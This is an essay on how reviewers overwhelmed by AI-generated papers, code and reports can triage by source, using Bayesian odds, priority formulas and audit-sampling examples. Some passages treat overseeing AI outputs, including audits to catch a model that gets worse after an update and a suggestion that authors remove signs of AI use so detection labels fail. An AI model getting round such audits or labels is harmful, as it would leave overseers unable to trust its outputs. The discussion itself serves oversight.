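# Judging AI outputs by their source when there are too many to review

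## Why can people not review everything AI systems produce?

AI systems can now write papers, reports and computer code much faster than people can check them. Journal editors, patent examiners, content moderators and programmers who approve other people's changes therefore have to choose what to read closely. They often choose based on where the work came from, such as whether the author is a known researcher, whether a person or a machine produced it, or how old the account is that submitted it. Reviewers did this long before AI, but they now have far more work to sort through.

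The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to the server's own figures in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Submissions grew by about 10% a year for eight years and then by about 40% a year for two. The September 2026 papers alone generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators. In October, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, even though it had just capped the number each author may send, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

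Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, stated in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. As Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, the company does not specify what counts as a contribution, so the 45-fold figure is hard to interpret. But even if it is ten times too high, engineers would have to read code four and a half times as fast as in 2024 to review all of it.

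Until recently, the effort of writing limited how many papers or patent applications a person could draft in a year, so institutions got used to reading each one properly.

### Load and capacity

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the problem as an inequality. Proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each one takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available, or review capacity. Ten examiners with 30 hours a week each have 300 hours between them. If an application takes ten hours, they can handle 30 a week. When 60 arrive, either half get no reading or each gets five hours.

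Both choices lower the chance that a reviewer catches any given error, and the institution may not notice. If 1,000 reports come in, 5% are faulty, and reviewers catch 80% of the faulty ones, they catch 40 and miss 10. If the volume then doubles with the same staff and the detection rate halves, they still catch 40 but miss 60. The error log looks the same as before because it includes only the faults that reviewers caught.

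Hiring helps less than one might expect. Naito lets the load V × L grow at a compound rate g, like interest on a debt, while capacity grows by a fixed amount each year, a fraction a of its starting level. If capacity starts at s times the load, overload arrives at the time t when

(1 + g)ᵗ = s(1 + at)

To show that this moment always comes, and comes only once, Naito takes logarithms and looks at the gap between the two sides:

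f(t) = t ln(1 + g) − ln s − ln(1 + at)

The gap starts out negative because capacity exceeds load. Its first term grows linearly and eventually exceeds the logarithm, so the gap must become positive at some point. Because the curve starts below zero and never bends downward, it can cross zero only once.

Adding review capacity delays overload only briefly, because the delay grows with the logarithm of capacity. If load grows 30% a year and there is no further hiring, doubling capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years, the time the load takes to double. Even a permanent 95% cut in load postpones it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth in load helps more. An office that starts with twice the capacity it needs lasts 2.6 years at 30% growth and about five years at 15%, which is why Naito proposes limiting the load that enters review.

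The mathematics is simple and correct, so how far to believe the conclusion depends on the assumptions. Naito calls the inequality an "uncalibrated hypothesis" because nobody has fitted it to the records of a real institution. Compound growth in load matches arXiv's last two years, but that is a short period and nothing compounds forever. The assumption that capacity grows linearly is more doubtful, because AI tools might speed up checking as well as writing. If capacity compounds too, overload comes only when load compounds faster. Naito doubts that AI checking solves the problem where a named person must answer for the result, because someone then has to check the AI checker. He also excludes work that a machine can verify mechanically, and fields where the institution controls its own intake. A company can tell its engineers to slow down, but a patent office has to take what arrives. In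 December 2025 the Japanese patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting.

### How overload feeds itself

Authors decide whether to submit a paper partly by guessing how carefully someone will read it, so the incoming volume depends on how well reviewers do their job. Naito's inequality doesn't account for this. Bergstrom and Gross modeled the authors' choice mathematically in *Will anyone review this paper?* (2025), which PLOS Biology published as *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (2026).

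The model has one prestigious journal with a fixed number of places. Each author has a rough private sense of how good their manuscript is. An author loses c by submitting and gains v if the manuscript is accepted, so it makes sense to submit whenever the chance of acceptance is at least c/v. If v is five times c, a one-in-five chance is enough. Reviewers observe the manuscript's quality with some random error.

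If a paper falls one point short of the journal's bar and reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of half a point, the paper gets in about 2% of the time. With a standard deviation of one point it gets in 16% of the time, and with two points, 31%. An author who knows the paper's quality and needs at least a one-in-five chance of acceptance would submit only in the third case. These figures assume a fixed bar. In the full model the bar moves because the journal has to fill its places, but noisier review still draws in more papers. The extra submissions then make reviewing worse, since editors must either ask more of their best reviewers or turn to less qualified ones, and that encourages still more authors to submit.

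Researchers, including Jessica Hullman (2026) in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, call this the "review death spiral". The name overstates what the model predicts. Bergstrom and Gross think the process is unlikely to continue until every author submits everything. They expect the review system to settle with more submissions and less reliable reviews, and to recover slowly after any sudden surge.

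The evidence for the two halves of the loop is uneven. There is some direct evidence that heavy loads make reviewing worse. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) offers estimates of review noise at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2025 as evidence that noise rises with scale. Naito cites clearer evidence from patent offices. When a promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets per application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. So reviewers with less time per item can become more lenient as well as less consistent.

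The claim that bad reviewing attracts weak papers rests mostly on the model. Submissions are rising. Hullman mentions reports of more than 17,000 in the latest cycle at ACL, a conference on language technology, up from about 10,000 the cycle before, and says that the machine-learning journal TMLR now receives as many submissions in 19 days as it used to receive in about 60. But AI makes papers easier to write, which would produce the same rise even if bad reviewing attracted no weak papers, so the counts don't confirm the claim. The model also treats the quality of each manuscript and the total number of manuscripts as fixed, and AI changes both. If anything, this makes the model's forecast too mild. Only the ratio of reward to effort matters to the author, so a tool that makes submitting easier has the same effect as a bigger prize.

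### Sorting before reading

A reviewer who cannot read everything has to choose what to read before reading it. This quick first decision, called triage, settles which outputs get content review and what happens to the rest. An editor does triage when she glances through forty manuscripts and sends twelve to reviewers. Content review is slower and checks whether the output itself is correct, safe or valuable, whoever made it. A patent examiner does content review when she compares an application's claims with earlier inventions.

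An output's provenance is which person, account, organisation or AI model made it, and how. If Claude wrote a piece of code and an engineer edited it, that history is the code's provenance. A quick signal is any feature that a reviewer can take in within seconds and that may predict quality, such as the age of the account that sent a bug report. Provenance and quick signals only partly overlap. A byline is a quick signal of provenance, but finding out whether the named person wrote the text may take longer than checking the text.

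Triage has three possible outcomes for any item:

- **Discard unread.** A journal turns a manuscript down because the topic is outside its field.
- **Pass unread.** A software team accepts a routine update from a trusted contributor without going through the lines.
- **Inspect.** Someone spends review capacity on the item and decides on its content.

An output counts as "unread" here if nobody has reviewed its content, even if someone has looked at its title or sender. Discarding or passing unread outputs saves time, but discarding loses good work and passing lets faults through. Neither mistake shows up by itself, because nobody read the item.

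Discarding some work without a full review can still be worthwhile. Bergstrom and Gross added desk rejection to their model, where the editor turns some papers away after a quick, fallible look. In the single-journal settings they tried, readers got better papers, reviewers had fewer to read, and authors wasted less effort on submissions that would fail. These gains shrank as the editor's first look became less accurate. Bergstrom and Gross also argue that journals sharing reviewers will desk-reject too few papers, because each journal gets the full benefit of a review while tired reviewers affect them all.

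### Editors and overseers

Whether a suspect source should get more or less attention depends on what the reviewer is trying to find. For example, a reviewer might have 100 hours to check reports that take an hour each. Sources A and B each send 1,000 reports, and 90% of A's reports are sound, compared with 60% of B's.

An editor looking for good work to publish reads source A, because a hundred hours of reading turns up 90 sound reports from A and 60 from source B. An overseer who needs to find faults before the reports go into use reads B, where the same amount of time turns up 40 faults, compared with 10 in A. They choose different sources even though they agree about how reliable each one is.

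| | Editor | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for | good work | faults |
| What happens to an item nobody reads | it goes unpublished | it goes into use |
| Typical costly mistake | losing a good item | letting a bad one through |
| Attention to a suspect source | less | more |

The second row explains most of the difference. A busy editor can sensibly ignore a source, because this only discards its work, and the worst result is a missed discovery. It would be alarming for a safety overseer to do the same, because this lets the work through with any faults it contains.

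The example treats all faults as equally harmful, but they seldom are. If each fault from A did five times as much harm as a fault from B, A's 10 faults would do more harm than B's 40, and the overseer should read A's outputs instead. That could well happen if people give their most trusted source the most sensitive work.

Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, uses decision theory to show that a signal has value only relative to a particular decision. She measures that value as the improvement an ideal decision-maker gets from seeing the signal. Her example is a simulation based on 100 psychology replication studies, in which a reviewer decides whether to flag a finding as fragile. The reviewer can see whether the original result was statistically significant and whether an exact repeat of the study succeeded. If the question is whether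 the effect was large enough to stand out from the noise, these two signals raise the ideal reviewer's accuracy from 79.4% to 92.5%. If the question is only whether the reported effect points in the right direction, accuracy is 78.3% with or without the signals, because nothing they could show would change the decision.

The signal is useful to both editors and overseers, but it leads them to opposite decisions. Many people do both jobs. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have had to deal with a flood of AI-written bug reports. When a report comes from an unfamiliar account and contains a page of smooth machine prose, a maintainer has good reason to read it last. If the same account submits a code change that the project wants to use, those same signs are a good reason to read every line.

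## Is it a mistake to judge a text by where it came from?

When curl's maintainers leave a bug report until last because of the account that sent it, its author can object that nobody has found anything wrong with the report. Logic textbooks call this suspected mistake the genetic fallacy, which LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* describes as trying to discredit a claim because of its origin when the origin is irrelevant to the claim. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of August Kekulé, the chemist who said he discovered the ring structure of benzene in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists had to test the structure itself, because the dream was no evidence for or against it.

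Philosophers often explain the genetic fallacy as confusing how someone arrived at a belief with what justifies it. Ward (2010) writes in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* that this distinction has been widely accepted since at least 1938, when Hans Reichenbach published *Experience and Prediction*.

The distinction means that Kekulé's dream is no reason to reject his ring, but it doesn't oblige anyone to test the ring. Suppose forty chemists had each proposed a structure for benzene and a laboratory had time to test ten. Its chemists could sensibly pick ten proposals from people whose earlier structures had held up. They wouldn't be claiming that the other thirty were wrong, only that those were less likely to be worth testing, and a proposer's past success is relevant to that. They would commit the fallacy if they tested the ring, got a good result and then rated the ring lower because it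 came from a dream.

So it is a fallacy to say "this argument is bad because a machine wrote it", but not to say "I won't read this because a machine wrote it". The second person may be wrong about how good machine-written work is, but that would be a factual error.

But most texts are only partly argument. The Fallacy Files points out that a liar's argument can be valid even though the liar's testimony deserves little credit. A bug report usually contains both testimony and argument. It states that a certain input crashed the program, then argues that an attacker could exploit the crash. A maintainer can check the argument by reading it but has to take the reporter's word for the crash until someone reproduces it.

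### When an argument makes its author irrelevant

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, explains when an author's identity stops mattering. He imagines Arthur hearing two surprising claims about rocks, one from Barry, a famous geologist, and one from Charles, a teenager with a long arrest record. Neither gives reasons, and Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. Arthur then hears two surprising claims about physics. David supports his with a detailed argument and references, while Ernie's argument has several steps that must be taken on faith. Arthur again gives 90% to David's claim and 10% to Ernie's.

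The two cases differ once Arthur learns more. If Barry and Charles give equally good technical arguments, and the references check out, Arthur should give little weight to Barry's fame. But if David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials, Arthur should still find David's claim far more believable than Ernie's.

Yudkowsky explains the difference with an idea from probability theory called screening off. Suppose a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time that it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing:

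P(slippery | sprinkler, night) = P(slippery | sprinkler) = 90%

Night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so anyone who can see the sprinkler can ignore the time. Yudkowsky thinks that arguments work the same way. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favor, and those arguments persuade experts. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, but a reader who already has the arguments doesn't need the sign:

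P(true | argument, expert) = P(true | argument)

This holds only if the reader knows the whole argument and can follow it. Yudkowsky accepts that no reader fully meets this condition. Experts are more likely to know of counterevidence that an argument leaves out, and some steps take decades of experience to judge. He would give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. But he also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and the algebra was enough to show that Jaynes was wrong.

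An overloaded reviewer is much further from knowing the whole argument. In the earlier example, 10% of source A's reports were faulty and 40% of source B's. These are their base rates, the shares that are faulty before anyone reads them. If a reviewer reads a report quickly and finds nothing wrong, the chance that it is faulty anyway is

P(faulty | no fault found) = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)]

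where b is the base rate and d is the share of faulty reports that a reading of this depth catches. The formula assumes that the reviewer never flags a sound report by mistake.

| Share of faulty reports the reading catches | Remaining chance of a fault, source A | Remaining chance of a fault, source B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (unread) | 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 5% | 25% |
| 90% | 1% | 6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

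The source becomes irrelevant only in the last row, where reading catches every fault. Before anyone reads the reports, the odds that a report is faulty are six times as high for B as for A. Reading multiplies both odds by 1 − d, so B's odds stay six times as high unless d is 1. But the gap in percentage points shrinks, from 30 to about 20 and then to about 5. After a skim, a reviewer still has good reason to trust A's report more. After a thorough reading, the difference may be too small to matter, unless a missed fault would do serious harm.

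Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, argue that a Bayesian account of argument can include a source's reliability, which traditional accounts leave out.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post disagreed about whether people defer to authority too much or too little in practice. One pointed out that the arguments people publish are often a small part of what convinced them. Someone replied that this was true, but that people who can partly evaluate an argument usually defer too much. Seventeen years later, another reader argued the opposite, that popular cranks do well because their audiences overestimate how much they understand. Nobody in the exchange offered data, but the later reader also noted that a single flaw can ruin an argument and that a partial check may miss it, as in the table's middle rows.

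### What a non-expert can find out about a source

A reader who can't check everything needs some way to judge the source. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts* (2001) how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. His novice is anyone who can't become an expert before the decision is due, whether because of time, cost or ability, so a competent reviewer with ten minutes per paper counts as a novice.

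Goldman uses an example to show why the source matters. You are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing cars. You have some reason to believe the descriptions, until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. You then no longer have a good reason to believe the descriptions, even though the words are the same.

He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have about an expert:

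- the arguments the expert gives, and how well they stand up to the rival's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including formal credentials
- the expert's interests and biases
- the expert's track record

The arguments help even when the novice can't judge them directly. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman puts less trust in quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are.

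On interests, he cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This gives a reader good reason to look harder at the company-funded studies, though it doesn't prove them wrong, since companies may choose to fund work on their more promising drugs.

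Agreement among experts can mislead. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Her endorsement raises a claim that started at 50% to 80%. If a second, equally reliable expert reaches the same view independently, the probability rises to 94%. If he merely repeats her, it stays at 80%. Goldman shows that the agreement of a second expert Y with a first expert X counts as extra evidence for a claim H only if

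P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

In other words, Y has to be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman's example of people who don't meet this condition is a guru's followers, who believe whatever he believes. Ten favorable reviews from ten copies of one AI model may come close to this, because the copies will tend to make the same mistakes.

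Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice today can't check a prediction that an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about eclipses. A maintainer can test an AI model the same way, by counting how many of its past code changes the project later had to undo, without knowing how the model works. But a new account has no record, and a model's record may not hold after an update.

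Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed", because novices can rarely look up the records they need. Credentials are easier to find, but novices need some knowledge of a field to tell which ones mean anything.

### Does AI text count as testimony?

Goldman's criteria are about people who stand behind what they say. TsviBT, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argues in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) that nobody stands behind text from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that powers chatbots. TsviBT concludes that people should not share such text as if they had written it, and that readers should not treat it as if a person had written it.

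TsviBT's central claim is that text does not screen off the thought behind it, which sounds like the reverse of Yudkowsky's claim. If two people publish identical texts after thinking in different ways, readers should still treat the texts differently. Readers want authors to stake their reputations on what they assert, so that people can keep track of who is reliable. They also want to ask follow-up questions and trace claims back to whoever first made them. Suppose David wants to shut Alice out of a group because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve, David has only one witness, and an AI summary with no sources makes that hard to discover.

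Two identical texts can deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose 20% of an AI model's drafts contain a serious error. One person posts a draft straight away. Another checks the same draft, with an 80% chance of catching any serious error, finds nothing and posts it unchanged. The first post has a 20% chance of containing a serious error, and the second about 5%. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's rule, which applies to readers who have fully checked the argument themselves, because TsviBT is writing about readers who have to take part of the text on trust.

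TsviBT also claims that there is no mind behind LLM text that investigates anything, corrects itself or runs experiments. This claim is less convincing now that AI agents routinely do such things. Even at the time, commenters objected that GPT-5 wrote code and corrected itself when it worked on hard science problems. TsviBT replied that the relevant kind of investigation produces new concepts. In another commenter's version of the argument, an LLM's text is not the testimony of the person who posts it, even if the LLM has a mind. A different reader noted that nearly the same objection applies to human ghostwriters, except that they cost too much to become a common problem.

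The best replies concern texts that don't rely on anyone's testimony. One commenter compared two imaginary posts. The first gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, which states that repeating a rule (halve even numbers, triple odd ones and add one) always leads to 1. The second collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses from interviews in nursing homes. If an LLM produced both, the number would be just as valuable, because anyone could check it, but the stories would be worthless. Another commenter made the same point about a computer-checked formal proof.

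Readers can learn more from a proof than whether a theorem is true. The mathematician Terence Tao argued in a November 2025 post on the Lean proof checker's forum that people who find a proof themselves learn from failed attempts and from comparing earlier work. Some of what they learn shows in how they write up the proof, such as in the order of the steps or a change of notation. A reader who wants to understand how to prove similar theorems may therefore need to consider who wrote the proof, even though that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds.

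Most real cases mix human and AI work. One commenter said AI help ranges from finding a synonym, through long back-and-forth drafting, to posting the output of a one-line prompt. TsviBT accepts that the objection weakens as the person changes more of the text. It may be better to ask how carefully the person checked the text than how much they changed, since the second person in the calculation above changed nothing.

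Even the sentences in a single post can differ in origin. Buck, a LessWrong user, published a well-received post that he wrote with Claude and heavily edited. A commenter picked out two passages, one about Buck's teenage years online, as the kind that would lose their value if an AI had made them up. Buck then released the draft he had written before using Claude, and it contained both passages word for word. Labeling the post "written with AI" would have been accurate, but it would have misled readers about those passages.

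### Not reading a text and judging it worse

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, the user midtermist12 published a post written with AI help, then complained in *midtermist12's quick takes* that the most popular comments were about spotting the AI rather than the post's ideas. Another user, titotal, replied that a long, structured text used to show that its author had put in some effort, but that with AI text it no longer does.

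midtermist12 agreed that readers could use signs of AI writing to decide what to read. But once they had read a text, it was "pure prejudice" to count the same flaws more heavily because an AI had helped write it. Police may use crime statistics to decide whom to investigate, the argument went, but a judge may not use them to lower the standard of proof.

A third user answered with two examples. An essay in Comic Sans, a font with an unserious reputation, might look like a waste of time, but anyone who reads the essay can then ignore the font. When a researcher with a history of data fraud writes a paper, however, an ordinary careful reading won't show whether the data are real. This user thought AI text might be closer to the fraudster's paper, because AI models make things up, may be more persuasive than the evidence justifies, and are less likely than a thoughtful author to have left a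 gap in an argument deliberately. midtermist12 called these the strongest points yet, but still wanted similar scrutiny for everyone.

If readers have checked everything that matters in a text, midtermist12 is right and they should ignore its source. If they have checked only part, the source still bears on the rest. Readers can reasonably be more suspicious of unchecked statistics in an AI-written paper, but an arithmetic error they have found is equally bad whoever made it. The source matters somewhat when they find a gap in the reasoning, because the gap is also a clue to how well the author has thought about the rest.

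Readers can also count the source twice. Someone who starts with a 40% estimate that a report from B is faulty, and finds nothing wrong in a reading that catches half of all faulty reports, should lower that estimate to 25%. If this reader then marks the report down again for its source, by the same sixfold factor in the odds, the estimate rises to 67%, which is higher than the original 40% even though the reader found nothing wrong.

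Choosing not to read a text is different from judging it to be worse, but the difference matters much less to writers who want to be read. Suppose an editor can read 100 of 200 essays. Half were written with AI help, and 20 of those are good, compared with 40 of the rest. If she reads only the essays written without AI help, she finds 40 good ones, whereas she would find about 30 by choosing at random. This is a sensible use of her time, and she needn't believe that any particular AI-assisted essay is bad. But the people who wrote the 20 good AI-assisted essays are as badly off as if she had read and rejected their work.

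The comparison with the police fails here because writers want an editor's attention, while police attention is a burden. People whom the police ignore lose nothing, and those they investigate can still get a fair trial. Writers whom an editor ignores never reach the stage where midtermist12's fair standard would apply. This matters more for a grant application or a report of a real security flaw than on a forum, where another user argued that wrongly dismissing a decent post "is really not that bad". midtermist12 later conceded a point in the readers' favor as well, that when writing took effort, people who wasted readers' time also wasted their own.

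### When the source is evidence

How much weight the source deserves depends partly on how hard the content is to check. Nobody needs to know who found the Collatz number, because a computer can test it. The veterans' stories are much harder to check, since that might mean finding the veterans and interviewing them again. In most papers and code changes, a reader can check some parts in minutes but has to take others on trust, so the source matters only for some of the claims.

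Judging a text by its source also requires that the source predict quality, and readers can't learn whether it does if they read only the sources they already trust. An editor who never opens AI-assisted essays won't notice if the share of good ones doubles. This problem is serious when the source is an AI model, because models have improved so quickly that an accurate impression from a year ago may be badly wrong today.

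Finally, the reader has to know what the source is. Suppose 40% of AI-written reports and 10% of human-written ones are faulty. Suppose also that AI wrote 60% of the reports labeled "AI" and 40% of those labeled "human". If the labeling errors are unrelated to quality, 28% of the reports labeled "AI" and 22% of those labeled "human" are faulty. The real difference between the sources is 30 percentage points, but a reader who relies on the labels sees a difference of only 6.

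People disagree about how good such labels are. Critics of Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, say it often wrongly flags work by African, Caribbean and non-native English writers. In *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, Jessica Hullman replies that no solid evidence supports this and that existing audits of non-native writers' texts challenge it. Labels that depend on how a text sounds, or on authors' honesty, are easier to defeat. midtermist12 openly disclosed using AI, but in the same thread, the person drafting the forum's rules on AI writing suggested that authors could keep their readers by removing the clear signs of AI use.

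## How should a reviewer with limited time choose what to read?

A reviewer who knows each output's source and how often each source produces faulty outputs still has to decide which ones to read. Suppose she receives 1,000 outputs a day from two AI systems and has time to read 50. Source A produces 900 of the 1,000, of which 1% are faulty, and Source B produces the other 100, of which 10% are faulty. She catches 80% of the faults in the outputs she reads, and everything she doesn't read goes into use. On an average day the outputs contain 19 faults, 9 from A and 10 from B.

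If the reviewer picks her 50 outputs at random, she catches 50 × 1.9% × 80% = 0.76 faults a day. If she reads only B's outputs, she catches 50 × 10% × 80% = 4 faults a day, about five times as many, even though nine in ten of B's outputs are sound. She still misses 15 faults a day, including all 9 from A.

### From a signal to a probability

The overseer may have other quick signals besides the source. Bayes' rule combines them, and it is easiest to use with odds:

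odds of a fault after the signal = odds before × P(signal | faulty) / P(signal | sound)

B's base rate of 10% means the odds of a fault are 1 to 9, and A's 1% means they are 1 to 99. Suppose the outputs are pieces of code, and 50% of the faulty ones have no test, compared with 20% of the sound ones. A missing test then multiplies the odds of a fault by 50/20, or 2.5. Since 50% of the faulty outputs and 80% of the sound ones do have a test, finding one multiplies the odds by 50/80, or 0.625.

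| Output | Odds of a fault | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| B, no test | 2.5 to 9 | 22% |
| B, with a test | 0.625 to 9 | 6.5% |
| A, no test | 2.5 to 99 | 2.5% |
| A, with a test | 0.625 to 99 | 0.6% |

An output from A with no test is still less likely to be faulty than one from B with a test, because the elevenfold difference in odds between the sources outweighs the effect of a missing test. But missing tests do help the overseer choose among B's outputs. About 23 of B's outputs have no test, and 5 of those are faulty. If she reads these 23 first and then 27 of B's others, she catches 5.4 faults a day instead of 4.

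The ratio of 2.5 is made up. A real reviewer would have to estimate it from outputs that someone has already checked, and be careful about multiplying several ratios. If every output without a test also lacks a description, because the same careless prompt caused both omissions, then the missing description adds no information. A reviewer who multiplied the odds by 2.5 again would put the chance of a fault in such an output from B at 41% when it is really 22%.

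### What an overseer should read first

A likely fault isn't always the one most worth looking for. An overseer should rank outputs by the harm she can expect to prevent per hour of reading:

priority = p × d × h / t

Here p is the probability of a fault, d is the chance that she catches it by reading, h is the harm it would do, and t is the time reading takes. She starts at the top of the list and reads until her time runs out. In the example so far, d, h and t are the same for both sources, so the ranking depends only on p.

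If A's faults do 20 times as much harm as B's, she should spend all 50 readings on A, even though A is the more reliable source. If one of B's faults does 1 unit of harm, reading an output from A prevents 0.01 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.16 units on average, and reading one from B prevents 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.08. When A's faults are only 10 times as harmful as B's, reading an output from either source prevents the same amount of harm on average.

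The other terms can reverse the order too. If B's faults are so subtle that she catches only 5% of them, B's priority falls to 0.005, below A's 0.008. She then does better to review A, and someone needs to find another way to check B, such as running its code on difficult inputs.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula, but with the chance of repairing an error in place of the chance of catching it. It points out that ranking items by value per hour is only a shortcut when they take different amounts of time. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours. Reading one report takes six hours and prevents 7 units of harm, while reading either of two others takes five hours and prevents 5 units. The six-hour report ranks first, but it leaves too little time for either of the others, so she prevents 7 units instead of the 10 she could have prevented by reading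 the other two. Computer scientists call finding the best combination a knapsack problem. The shortcut loses little when each item takes a small part of the available time, as in the example with 50 readings.

Park and colleagues tested their formula on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. They had made half of the answers wrong by altering correct ones. A reviewer could check 144. Ranking by the probability of error alone and ranking by the full formula both filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers. But the source material was enough to correct about 102 of the wrong answers picked by the full formula, compared with only about 43 of those picked by probability of error alone.

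This advantage depends on weights for harm and repairability that the researchers set by hand, and it disappeared when they raised the inputs to the repairability weights by 0.2. The full formula also left more serious errors unread. Weighted by severity, 67% of the wrongness stayed outside the queue, up from 55%. In one run, the reviewer saw none of the answers that overstated how widely a finding applied, because these had the lowest repairability score. The researchers' measure also gives credit only for repairing an answer, but many overseers can withhold a bad output instead, so catching a fault matters more to them than being able to fix it.

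### A simulated audit queue

In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch It?*, Arslan (2026) tested what happens when an auditor has too much to review and someone reorders the queue. AI agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, played hospital staff during a disaster. Some assessed patients, some allocated scarce beds and some audited the allocations. The patients came in pairs with identical medical needs but one irrelevant difference, such as nationality, religion or phone brand. Arslan counted a pair as biased if the two patients got different outcomes.

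When the auditors could review everything, they reviewed all the biased pairs and caught 81.6% of them. When they could do only one review per step of simulated time, they reviewed 65.6% of the biased pairs and caught 85.7% of those. The difference between the two catch rates is well within chance, so the overloaded auditors didn't become noticeably more careless. They missed more bias overall because they left about a third of the biased pairs unreviewed.

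Arslan then reran the 48 overloaded episodes. This time the auditors started with decisions that denied a patient treatment or whose written reasons mentioned a protected attribute, instead of taking cases in order of arrival. Coverage rose from 65.6% to 91.7% with no extra reviews. The share of biased pairs they caught rose from 56.2% to 79.2%, but that increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.092).

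The percentages fit 21 of 32 biased pairs in the first run and 22 of 24 in the second. If those are the counts, the two queues weren't tested on quite the same decisions, even though Arslan reused the same patients. At the first run's rate, the auditors would have covered about 16 of the second run's 24 pairs, so the improvement is about six pairs.

The risk signals were also more closely tied to the fault than most real signals are. A pair is biased when one patient gets a different outcome from the other, which will often mean that one of them was refused a bed, so putting refusals first is close to searching for the bias itself. The simulation supports ranking a queue when a strong signal is available, but it used one model and few biased cases, and it doesn't show how much ranking would help in a real hospital or software team.

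### When an editor should stop reading

An editor loses nothing but a possible discovery when she leaves an output unread, so she can ask of each one whether it is worth opening at all. She should read it if

g × v > c

where g is the chance that it is good, v is its value if it is good, and c is the cost of reading it.

Suppose the 1,000 daily outputs are research notes, and an editor wants the ones worth publishing. A note must be more than free of faults to qualify, so suppose that only 5% of A's notes and 1% of B's are good enough. If a good note is worth ten hours of her time and each note takes 15 minutes to read, she should read any note with more than a 2.5% chance of being good, which means all of A's notes and none of B's.

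But she can't read 900 notes from A. She has time for only 50, so each note she reads takes the place of another that might be better. With no other signals, she can do no better than pick 50 of A's notes at random. She should skip any note with less than a 5% chance of being good, even if it would be worth 15 minutes when she had more time.

One of B's notes can still make her list if it has a good signal. Suppose some notes come with data that others can rerun, and this is ten times as common among good notes as among the rest. Such data raises the odds that a note from B is good from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. The note is then more likely to be good than a typical note from A, but less likely than a note from A with the same signal. An editor who discards everything from B before looking at other signals may therefore miss some of the best candidates.

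Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, built a tool to help researchers choose which papers to read. It plots each paper's score from an automated reviewer against how novel the paper is compared with the rest of the collection. They applied it to 103 papers by FARS, an AI system that wrote over 166 papers in more than 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. They don't claim that the tool checks whether the science is right.

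The automated scores may not narrow the choice much, since 75.7% of the papers scored between 5 and 6. If the scores are off by half a point either way, an editor can't reliably rank most of these papers. Pal and Mueller suggest that people spend more time on borderline papers than on the rest. This makes sense if reading a borderline paper could change the decision about it, but an editor who only wants the few best papers should probably start with the highest scores and the most novel ideas.

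### What ten readings of a trusted source buy

In the overseer's example, she catches 4 faults a day if she reads only outputs from B. If she reads 40 from B and 10 from A, she catches 3.28, because the 10 from A yield 0.08 faults where 10 more from B would have yielded 0.8. She catches 0.72 fewer faults a day, but she finds out if A gets worse.

Suppose an update raises A's fault rate from 1% to 10%. A now makes 90 faulty outputs a day instead of 9, and an overseer who reads only B can't see the change. If she does ten random audits of A a day, meaning full readings of outputs picked by chance, she might raise the alarm when she finds two or more faults among the 50 outputs she reads in five days. If A has got worse, she has a 97% chance of raising the alarm in that time. If A is still at 1%, the chance of a false alarm is 9%, or six or seven false alarms a year.

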